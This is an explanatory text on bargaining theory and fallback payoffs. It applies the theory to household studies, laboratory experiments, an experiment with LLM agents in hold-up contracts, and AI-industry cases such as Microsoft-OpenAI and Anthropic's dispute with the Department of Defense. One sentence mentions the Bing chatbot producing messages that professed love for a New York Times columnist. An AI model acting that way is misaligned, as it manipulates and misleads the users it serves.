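Until 1977, British families received much of their support for children as a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979, the government had gradually replaced it with a cash payment to the mother. If couples pool their income and decide as one person would, what they buy should depend only on their total income, not on which parent receives it.

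*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) compared spending in the UK's Family Expenditure Survey before and after the reform. Families with children shifted spending towards women's and children's clothing and away from men's. *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* (Fisher, 2015) reports estimates from Ward-Batts's later study of the same reform, which covered about 15,750 households. Spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's clothing fell by about 43%. These are large changes for a transfer worth 6% of the average household's spending.

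The comparison over time is the weak point, since anything else that changed in the late 1970s could have produced the same pattern. Hotchkiss (2005), in a paper also titled *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that childless couples also began spending relatively more on women's clothing, although the reform gave them nothing. The explanations she tested did not rule out either bargaining or pooling. Ward-Batts looked at a wider range of goods and found no similar shift among childless couples. The clothing result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, but Hotchkiss's criticism isn't conclusive either.

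A 2003 tax credit reform offered a second test. Before the reform, the credits usually came with the father's wages. Afterwards, a large part went to the children's main carer, who was the mother in 87% of couples. Fisher studied 3,757 couples with children, treating those where the man's take-home pay was in the bottom quarter as the group the reform affected and those where it was in the middle half as the control group.

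This time clothing showed no clear response. Fisher estimates a rise of 14.5% for women's clothing (95% range about −11% to +47%) and 4.7% for men's (about −25% to +46%). The women's range includes Ward-Batts's 22% rise, but the men's range excludes her 43% fall. Fisher suggests that clothes had become cheap enough that couples argued about them less.

Other spending did change, with gambling falling by 34% and home improvements rising sharply. Fisher gives the rise as 108.6%, but the coefficient he reports implies that spending on home improvements rose to nearly twelve times its earlier level. That level was only £1.31 a week, so a few large building projects could greatly affect the estimate.

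Fisher uses the fallback to explain the home improvements. A father who thinks the marriage may end, and expects to be the one who moves out, would rather spend money on a holiday now than on a kitchen he may not keep. If the mother gains influence, the couple spends more on the house. Consistent with this, spending on holidays fell in the most affected families.

The effects of the two reforms fit the separate-spheres model better than the divorce model, but they could arise without any bargaining, because a mother who receives the money may be the one who spends it. The effects may also fade, since in the separate-spheres model couples who marry after such a reform can agree in advance on a transfer that offsets it.

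Evidence from poorer countries is also mixed. Jayachandran and Voena (2025) conclude in *Women's Power in the Household* that transfers aimed at women have had inconsistent effects on their power, while giving women more control over their own earnings has had clearer benefits.

### Marriage markets and divorce laws

Divorce law and the number of other people a spouse could marry change exit payoffs more directly than a child allowance does. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix studied both, using 1988 data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They measured the ratio of men to women in each spouse's marriage market and how favourable the state's divorce laws were to women.

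Their model treats a gain in power as extra income for the spouse who gains it. Someone with more income can afford to work less, so a wife with better prospects outside the marriage should work fewer hours and her husband more. The results went in this direction, and the authors call the effects sizable. But a single year of data can't separate the effect of a state's divorce laws from other differences between states. States with laws that favour women may also have different jobs or attitudes to married women's work.

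Studies that follow states over time can deal with this problem better. Stevenson and Wolfers (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, compared American states that introduced unilateral divorce at different times. Unilateral divorce lets one spouse end the marriage alone. They found that suicide among women fell by 8% to 16% in states that made the change, and that domestic violence fell by roughly 30%. Many couples who never divorced may have benefited, because a spouse who can leave can credibly threaten to do so in response to abuse. However, the statewide totals also include people whose violent marriages ended. Only an improvement within surviving marriages is evidence about bargaining, and the totals don't show how large that improvement was.

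Voena's *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (2015) found that in states that divided property equally, the introduction of unilateral divorce was associated with higher household savings and lower employment among married women. Voena interprets this as a transfer to wives who had been getting less than half. That interpretation depends on her model, which assumes limited commitment and so can't test that assumption.

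Divorce laws also affect who marries. After states adopted unilateral divorce, more people stayed single and a larger share of newlywed couples had two earners. If a comparison mixes existing and new couples, a change in who marries may therefore look like a change in how spouses bargain. Existing couples are a better test of bargaining because the law changed their exit payoffs after they had married.

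### Whether past wages still matter

In the three-release example, E's expired offer affected the last release only under limited commitment. Economists have looked for similar lasting effects in couples.

Chiappori and colleagues credit Mazzocco with the first test of full commitment, published in 2007. Under full commitment, news that arrives after the wedding can't change the weights. Mazzocco tested this with American data on consumption and rejected full commitment. Researchers have since also rejected it in Japan, but a rejection doesn't show whether couples have limited commitment or none. In 2025 Theloudis and co-authors, including Chiappori, added past wages to the test. Using American data on working hours, they strongly rejected both full commitment and no commitment.

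The 2026 European study by Chiappori and colleagues also tests whether hours of work move in the predicted direction. As in the study of divorce laws, a spouse whose preferences gain weight should take more leisure. A spouse's own current wage can't be used for this test, because a higher wage also makes an hour of work more rewarding. Once the analysis accounts for the couple's income and wealth, the remaining wage changes should affect a spouse's hours as follows.

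| Unexpected wage rise | Full commitment | No commitment | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's wage, this year | No effect | More hours | More hours |
| Own wage, last year | No effect | No effect | Fewer hours |
| Partner's wage, last year | No effect | No effect | More hours |

The sample covers 39,804 couples in 15 countries between 2005 and 2019, with both partners in work. The study rejects full commitment at the 5% level in nine countries, and at the 10% level in Hungary and Spain too. It can't reject full commitment in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia or the UK. When the test of no commitment includes the predicted direction for the partner's current wage, it rejects no commitment at the 5% level in eight countries. The study doesn't reject limited commitment at that level in any country, though the result is close in Greece, where the p-value is 0.087.

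Failing to reject a model is weaker evidence for it than confirming its predictions. In the four countries where the tests also fail to reject full commitment, the data are too imprecise to favour either model. In France, men reduced their hours the year after their partners received an unexpected pay rise, which is one of the larger effects and the opposite of the predicted response.

The effects are also small. In most countries that fit the expected pattern, a 10% rise in last year's wage changes this year's hours by at most 1% by changing the weight on each partner's preferences. In Italy and Luxembourg, the figure is as high as 3%. A wage rise of the same size typically changes hours by around 5% through the ordinary response to higher pay per hour.

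A small average change in the weights is hard to interpret, because the updating rule changes them only when one spouse would otherwise leave. The European averages could come from a few large changes, as the rule predicts, or from many tiny ones. Chiappori and colleagues say their test could in principle be run on each household separately, but their data follow couples for at most four years.

Savings could also explain the effect of a spouse's own past wage. Someone who earned unexpectedly well last year has more savings and may work less this year for that reason alone. The study controls for wealth, but has to estimate it from interest, dividends and other returns. The partner's hours provide a better check, because extra savings should reduce those hours while a loss of bargaining power should raise them. But the evidence is weakest here, because the weight's response to the partner's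 wage is mostly too small or too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Equal division in the laboratory

Experimenters can set fallback payoffs directly instead of inferring them from wages or laws. Suppose two people are dividing £10, and one can leave with £4 while the other would get nothing. If the £4 belongs in the threat point, the Nash solution gives the person with the £4 option £7. Under the outside-option principle, that person gets only £5, because leaving with £4 is worse than an equal split. If the option is worth £6, the two predictions are £8 and £6.

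In the experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton that favoured the outside-option principle, pairs of subjects made alternating offers over a shrinking sum. Options worth less than half the sum can't provide strong support for the principle, because people who simply like equal division would also split the sum equally. An option worth more than half is a better test, since its owner would take it rather than accept an equal split. But subjects who split the money equally whenever both would accept it, and otherwise gave the owner just enough to stay, would behave exactly as the principle predicts without following the reasoning behind it.

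In *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?* (2013), Anbarci and Feltovich had subjects play repeated bargaining games with changing opponents and varied both sides' fallbacks. A subject's fallback was what they got if the two sides failed to agree, so it belonged in the threat point. Both sides knew both fallbacks and the sum they were dividing. Under the Nash solution, a risk-neutral party should get 50p more in the agreement for each extra £1 of fallback. Outcomes moved in the predicted direction but by much less, whether subjects made simultaneous demands or bargained freely, and with sums that differed by a factor of four.

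Anbarci and Feltovich show that concern for the other person's payoff can explain why people respond so weakly to fallback payoffs, while risk aversion can't. The sums in laboratory experiments are small, and strangers have little reason to press an advantage. A company with hundreds of jobs at stake might respond more strongly.

The difference matters for E and C when they can pay each other. The Nash solution predicts that reducing E's fallback loss from 100 to 34 would bring E a payment of 33 from C. If real partners responded half as strongly, C would pay only 16.5, but they would still release after 6 months, so an outsider who saw only the release date would miss the weak response.

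Experiments on hold-up show the same tendency to share. According to *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Ellingsen and Johannesson found that subjects who couldn't communicate invested little, but those who managed to coordinate mostly reached fair outcomes. When subjects could talk, promises and threats reduced hold-up, and fairness made the promises more believable than the threats. Sloof and co-authors gave the party that didn't invest an outside option. In theory, an option valuable enough to set the price solves the hold-up problem, but in the laboratory investment still fell short of the efficient level. With a less valuable option, hold-up was less of a problem than predicted.

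### A contract experiment with two AI models

Yao and colleagues tested whether AI agents built on large language models show this human tendency. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product, so the seller's fallback at the time of the sale is zero, however much it has already spent.

The experiment used four contract arrangements from Hoppe and Schmitz's earlier study of people. An option here is the buyer's right to purchase the product for $15,000 after seeing whether the seller has adapted it.

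| Arrangement | If the seller adapts the product | Theory predicts adaptation | Human pairs that adapted | AI pairs that adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Buyer names a price | No | 41.5% of 53 | 0% |
| Fixed price | Buyer must pay $15,000 | No | 23.4% of 64 | 0% |
| Option | Buyer pays $15,000 or there is no sale | Yes | 90.9% of 55 | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer pays $15,000 or names another price | No | 67.2% of 64 | 0% |

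The last two rows differ only in what the buyer can do after declining to pay $15,000. With the plain option, the buyer would get nothing by declining, so it pays and gains $7,000. With the renegotiable option, it can decline and then offer the seller almost nothing for a product worth $22,000, and a seller with no other customer will accept. A contract that worsens the buyer's fallback therefore protects the seller's investment, as some arrangements for E and C did.

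The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in three pairings of seller and buyer. They played 1,440 games across 96 business scenarios. Some of these games used a fifth arrangement, which added a non-binding reference price of $15,000 to the case with no contract, but the reference price made no difference. In a separate set of questions, buyers never offered more than $1,000 for an adapted product, so sellers were right not to expect more.

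People behaved very differently when the option was renegotiable. Hoppe and Schmitz think the $15,000 served as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to, even though the buyer could ignore it. The AI agents showed no sign of this. The comparison is limited because the human subjects had their own incentives and a different interface, and there were only about 60 pairs for each contract.

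Yao and colleagues instructed each agent, in the system prompt, to maximise its own side's profit, which alone could explain the lack of fairness. They therefore repeated three of the arrangements without that instruction, and no adaptation decision changed. The explicit instruction wasn't necessary to produce these decisions, but half of the new prompts still described the payoffs as profit, and every agent still acted for a named company in a one-off deal. The repetition didn't test how an agent would behave if its owner asked it to be fair or to look after a long relationship.

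The agents might also have been repeating a textbook answer, since hold-up is a standard example in economics. The researchers checked this by changing the numbers. In one version, the buyer would pay the option price of $10,000 even for an unadapted product worth $14,000, so adapting it would only add costs. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted. In another version, adapting would secure the sale but lose money. No seller adapted there either, but only nine games got that far, all with Opus as the seller.

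Another test varied procedural power by letting either the buyer, who made the investment, or a pricing program name the final price. Opus and Sol invested only when they could name the price, and chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions. Two smaller models did worse when they could name the price. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000, mostly because it offered far more than the program would have accepted, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost $31,800. Telling the models how the program would react reduced Luna's average loss to $37,200 and Haiku's to $5,100, so an advantage in the bargaining procedure is worth much less to an agent that doesn't recognise it.

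Yao and colleagues review other experiments with similar results. Kirshner and co-authors found in 2025 that AI agents hiring workers chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often relied on bonuses based on trust. In an earlier study by Kitadai and co-authors, prompts that encouraged stronger reasoning moved agents closer to the theoretical solution of a take-it-or-leave-it game and further from human behaviour.

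### How the predictions have fared

The prediction with the broadest support is that improving one partner's fallback moves a joint decision towards that partner's preferences. The effect is in the predicted direction for American couples under different divorce laws and for laboratory subjects with different disagreement payoffs. The child-benefit evidence is consistent with the prediction but less secure. Past wages also seem to affect couples' decisions in much of Europe, an effect predicted by limited commitment but not by fresh bargaining.

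The evidence supports the predicted size of these effects less well. People in laboratories respond less to their fallbacks than predicted, and the effects of past wages on European couples are small. The evidence on which fallback matters is also incomplete. For a pair like E and C, with E's exit loss at 34 and stalemate losses of 100, the laboratory results favour a date close to 5.83 months over month 4. They don't show whether the partners would reach that date by reasoning about exit or by starting from the middle of the year and giving E just enough to stay.

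No study discussed here directly tests the formula for implied weights. A direct test would require measuring both parties' payoffs and fallbacks on known scales, then observing a decision in which neither could pay the other. Household researchers instead infer the weights from behaviour. Most experimenters have people divide money, and in that case the implied weights can stay equal however much the fallbacks differ.

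The experiment with Opus and Sol didn't test the effect of the seller's fallback, which was zero in every game. Suppose another customer would pay $5,000 for the ordinary product and $14,000 for the adapted one. The original buyer would have to match those prices, so even without a contract, adapting would bring the seller an extra $9,000 at a cost of $8,000. If AI sellers then began to adapt, it would show that they respond to a fallback as well as to the wording of a contract. A version with the same outside offer for both products would show whether AI buyers pay only enough to match it, as the outside-option principle predicts, or share the remaining gain.

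## Joint decisions on releasing AI systems

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets the partners' fallback payoffs, and the partners rarely publish them, so an analyst has to estimate them from announcements, court rulings and press reports. Recent dealings involving AI companies provide some evidence of this kind. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review releases, then rewrote their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over how the military may use Anthropic's Claude models. Competing AI companies have also made promises about safety and speed that no court will enforce.

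### The safety board and the India test

Microsoft began its partnership with OpenAI in 2019 by investing $1 billion and supplying computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. Microsoft (2023) described the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board in an update for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies agree on capability thresholds, and when a model reaches one, the board reviews it before it is first released or used in further products. The companies established this process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of its own products.

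So the companies had agreed on a procedure for deciding on releases, but not on the decisions. In its account of the board, Microsoft mentions no penalty for skipping a review. Unless their contract contained one, the procedure was closer to a promise than to an enforceable veto.

Microsoft reportedly broke that promise in 2022. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for the New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. OpenAI had advised against the test, and the joint board had not cleared it. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 and confirmed that they had only after the investigation appeared. In 2023 it had told Semafor that its chat tests in India began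 in late 2020 with earlier models.

The accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his board about the test, which suggests he knew. Altman also told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

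We can only infer what each side stood to get from a breakdown. Microsoft already had access to the model, a search engine to put it in and servers to run it on, so its position was much like E's when E can release alone. OpenAI could have complained, held back later models or ended the partnership. But it depended on Microsoft for computing power, and in 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that control of capital and computing power can give a partner influence well beyond its formal rights. Even directors devoted to the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail.

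With fallbacks like these, bargaining theory predicts a release close to what Microsoft wanted and little retaliation from OpenAI. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored", which fits the prediction of little retaliation. But the theory doesn't explain why Microsoft went around the board. If both sides knew how weak OpenAI's position was, the board could have approved a small test with a few conditions, and the companies would have avoided a breach.

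There are more ordinary explanations. Microsoft's engineers may have seen the test as a continuation of the ones they had run since 2020 rather than a deployment that needed approval. The people who would have objected also may not have heard about it in time. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting. People can't punish a breach they don't know about, so the lack of retaliation is weak evidence about OpenAI's fallback.

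The theories of relational contracts differ on what happens after a partner breaks a promise. In contractual equilibrium, that partner has to make up for the breach before it is back on good terms. Under repeated negotiation, the partners ignore the breach when they negotiate again. The aftermath of the India test looks more like repeated negotiation, because neither account of the test describes Microsoft making amends and the large investment followed within about a year. However, OpenAI may have won concessions in private.

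Microsoft also seems to have overridden OpenAI's advice on the wider launch. *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (Business Standard) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that both companies hurried to reassure the public after the chatbot produced messages professing love for a New York Times columnist. Microsoft's choice of date thus hurt OpenAI too, just as E's early release adds to C's loss.

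### The AGI clause

Under the original contract, exclusive rights to the technology would also revert to OpenAI once it achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at intellectual tasks. The definition was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Reuters considers too vague to prevent a dispute. A judge would have as much trouble applying it as applying a contract that required E and C to release their system when it was safe enough.

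The clause affected both fallbacks. If relations broke down, OpenAI could announce that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft could contest the claim. Reuters reports that OpenAI sends Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and that these payments would essentially stop with AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year, so it pays Microsoft $10 billion a year. A successful declaration two years before the payments were due to end would save it $20 billion. If the declaration had a one-in-four chance of being upheld, the threat would be worth $5 billion to OpenAI, less the cost of the dispute.

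The October 2025 agreement made that threat harder to use, because an independent panel now had to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft kept a 27% stake in OpenAI and rights to some of its technology until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI became free to pursue other partnerships or a stock-market listing. Reuters suggests that the companies settled because longer negotiations might have hurt them both. If so, their payoffs during a stalemate probably mattered more than what either would get by leaving.

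The amendment of 27 April 2026 removed the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The cap can partly replace the clause for OpenAI, since both limit how much it pays. But a court can check a running total of payments much more easily than whether a system is generally intelligent. Reuters describes a similar change in catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and other disasters. After vague terms led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, issuers moved towards triggers such as wind speed at a particular place.

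These terms may be a poor guide to OpenAI's bargaining power, because OpenAI may not have negotiated with one set of interests. A nonprofit controls the business, and the nonprofit's aims can differ from the managers' aims. David Schizer, a former law school dean, testified as an expert for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports his view that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly evaluating what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake is now worth an estimated $200 billion, and Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more. If he is right, poor oversight may explain the terms as much as a weak fallback does.

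### Whether other clouds changed the terms

Until April 2026, OpenAI sold its models largely through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The table combines OpenAI's announcement with details from Reuters and from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment | Which side gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Largely on Azure | Any cloud, with Azure usually first | OpenAI |
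| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from OpenAI models on Azure | None | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20% of revenue, essentially ending with AGI | Same percentage through 2030, with a cap | Depends on the cap and on when AGI arrives |

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon Web Services prompted the talks. Microsoft worried that this could break the Azure contract. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks. Amazon had also contributed heavily to OpenAI's recent $110 billion fundraising. So OpenAI had another place to sell and another source of money, and exclusivity ended soon afterwards.

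That sequence doesn't show that OpenAI bargained harder. Suppose sales through Amazon are worth 30 to OpenAI and cost Microsoft 20 in lost business. If the contract clearly forbids them, OpenAI can buy Microsoft's permission for anything from 20 to 30, and splitting the gain equally gives a price of 25. If a court is equally likely to allow or forbid the sales, OpenAI's fallback is worth 15 and Microsoft's is a loss of 10, so an equal split gives a price of 12.5. If a court would certainly allow them, OpenAI pays nothing.

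Exclusivity ends in all three cases because the sales are worth more to OpenAI than they cost Microsoft. Amazon's interest makes the change worthwhile, and the strength of OpenAI's legal position determines the price. E and C's side payments worked the same way, since the fallbacks determined who paid and how much but did not affect the date.

We would therefore need to know what Microsoft received for giving up exclusivity to tell whether the Amazon option improved OpenAI's terms. Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI 20% of its revenue from OpenAI models on Azure, which may be part of it. The cap favors OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the amount. It seems very likely that the Amazon option led to the amendment, but we don't know whether it also gave OpenAI a larger share of the gains.

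Microsoft may also have agreed partly because it owns 27% of OpenAI, and not because OpenAI had become better able to leave. The stake gives Microsoft about a quarter of any increase in OpenAI's value, which in the example would reduce its loss from 20 to about 12.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic had supported the US military since June 2024 and had a contract worth $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*. Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had not settled how the military could use Claude in future. This decision concerned permitted uses rather than a release date, but it resembles a joint release decision because the Department could keep using Claude under contract only on terms that both sides accepted.

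Most of the primary documents come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes months of negotiations that reached an impasse over two uses Anthropic would not support, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic would support all other lawful national security uses. TechInformed relays Anthropic's account that the Department of War would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

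On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement about the demand that the Department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never publicly applied to an American company. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation. Around the same time, the president announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI became public.

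Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would challenge it in court. He also described productive conversations with the Department over the previous several days, so talks had evidently continued after Hegseth's announcement.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to lift a related designation under another law. Lin ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal. In September, the Department reported that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

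### What each side could fall back on

Losing the $200 million contract would hardly have hurt Anthropic, since it was worth about 0.02% of the $965 billion valuation at which the company has since raised money. The wider threat was more serious because Anthropic could have lost many customers. Hegseth had implied that any company doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to require this, and that a designation could restrict only the use of Claude in work for the Department.

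The argument about the designation's scope was thus about Anthropic's fallback. Suppose that accepting the Department's terms would have lowered Anthropic's payoff by 10, losing the contract by 1, and a boycott by every military contractor by another 40. Anthropic then does better to refuse if it thinks the chance of a boycott is below 22.5%. The numbers are invented, but the example helps to show why Anthropic explained the law to its customers on the day of the announcement. A customer who leaves out of fear does as much damage as one who leaves because the law requires it. In Amodei's account, the letter of 4 March confirmed the narrow reading. The Next Web (2026) likewise reports that contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their work with the Pentagon.

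The Department had also arranged to use models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But the military already used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and replacing it took months. The Department's loss from a breakdown was therefore probably highest in the first weeks, during what Amodei called major combat operations, and fell as replacements came into service.

Nash's model of threats explains the designation fairly well, since the Department accepted some disruption among its own contractors to worsen Anthropic's fallback. Anthropic's response is much harder to explain as bargaining. When the Department needed Claude most, Amodei offered to keep supplying it at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required. A company interested only in better terms would have used the Department's dependence as leverage, or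 at least charged for the help. Anthropic may have cared about the soldiers who relied on Claude, as Amodei wrote, or about how customers and courts would judge it. In either case, an estimate that counts only Anthropic's income from the contract leaves out an important part of its payoff.

### Why the talks may have failed

If both sides had known each other's payoffs, they should have parted only if no arrangement was better for both than parting. There may have been no such arrangement. The Department may have found any exception unacceptable because a supplier would be limiting what the military could do, and Anthropic may have found the two uses unacceptable at any price. Money can't settle such a disagreement, just as no payment would persuade some parents to accept a divorce in which they would see less of their children.

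Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg offer a different explanation in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's board oversees its mission of developing AI safely, so the company judges military contracts by that mission first. OpenAI's nonprofit parent now uses profits to fund charitable work, so OpenAI can more easily present a defence contract as a way to fund good causes. On this view, Anthropic would have refused whatever its fallback was, whereas the bargaining account implies that it would have given in once the fallback became bad enough.

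The refusal in February can't show which of these explanations is right, because Anthropic apparently didn't believe that the Department could impose a boycott. The company's declaration that no amount of intimidation would change its position can't show this either, because a negotiator who planned to give way later would have written the same thing.

Judge Lin's ruling suggests a third motive, retaliation. She found that, according to the Department's own records, it had designated Anthropic because of the company's "hostile manner through the press", and she called this illegal. Punishing a critic isn't an attempt to get better terms from that critic, but it could be an attempt to get them from other suppliers, who would learn what happens to a company that holds out. A reputation for carrying out threats would help the Department in later negotiations, much as imitating a stubborn party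 does in Abreu and Pearce's model. The court record doesn't rule out that bargaining motive, but it supports retaliation more directly.

### Promises among rivals

Competing AI companies have no joint system to release and no contract about how fast to develop AI. If they don't agree to slow down, each develops as fast as it judges best, so their fallback is a race.

OpenAI tried to address this problem in its charter. Amodei, who worked there at the time, advocated a "merge and assist" clause, which would have required OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and to give that rival its resources. Tech Brew reports that the clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and that he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. A promise to help a rival is unreliable if a partner who would lose from it can block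 it.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. A large lead reduces that risk, so the new condition is consistent with a company whose fallback is a race. Commercial pressure, or doubts about whether a pause by one company makes anyone safer, could also have produced the change.

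On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

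The specific promises in these statements concern evaluators, auditors and controls, not the pace of AI development. This fits the theory of self-enforcing agreements, because a company that accepts an evaluator loses fairly little if its rivals break their word, whereas one that slows down could lose its position. But competitors who agree to delay their products may also break competition law, as the drug companies found, and that would discourage them from promising a slower pace even if they trusted one another. A company that mainly wants to head off binding rules would also choose promises that demand little of it.

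### An experiment with a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave when their fallback is a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people, each playing a company that competed with one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

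Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

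These rules imply the following average earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| The player's choices | The rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who race earn 27 each and two who stay safe earn 59 each, so a pact to stay safe would be worth 32 to each. But the pact would be fragile, because a player who plays Unsafe for a single round against a rival who always plays Safe wins by half a step. This raises the winner's average payoff to 103, since the risk of a setback is still small. The rival can respond only if there is another round, so the players face the same problem as E and C do with a last instalment.

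Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and whether risk-averse people would play more safely than others. The data supported neither hypothesis. A pact would have been worth 52 when the maximum risk was 90% and 32 when it was 60%, yet participants chose Unsafe about equally often in both cases.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. The p-value for this effect is 0.048 if the analysis includes each participant's choice in the first round and 0.113 if it doesn't. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival showed the opposite pattern and were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead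 they were. So the evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is suggestive at best.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han point out that even this is an association, not a proven effect, because each choice depends on everything that came before it.

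If AI companies behave like the experiment's participants, promises to match a rival's conduct are more likely to work than unconditional ones, and one visible breach could lead to others. The September exchange between Amodei and Altman began with this kind of matching. But the participants risked only their own earnings, while an unsafe AI system can harm people who have no part in the race. Every group in the experiment also faced the same competition, so the results can't show how much safer people would have been without a rival.

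### Estimating the fallbacks

An analyst of a real case should use only what the parties could have known when they made the decision. Anthropic refused the Department's demand before it had seen the designation letter, so the letter's narrow scope isn't evidence of the loss Anthropic expected at the time.

The next step is to work out who could act alone if the talks stopped, which depends on who controls the model weights, computing power and licences. The stalemate and exit payoffs need separate estimates. For OpenAI in April 2026, a stalemate probably meant a legal dispute over Amazon while the Azure contract continued. Exit would have meant giving up its main cloud supplier, a much larger step. Plans and announcements about Amazon are evidence about the stalemate payoff, but they are weak evidence about OpenAI's ability to do without Microsoft.

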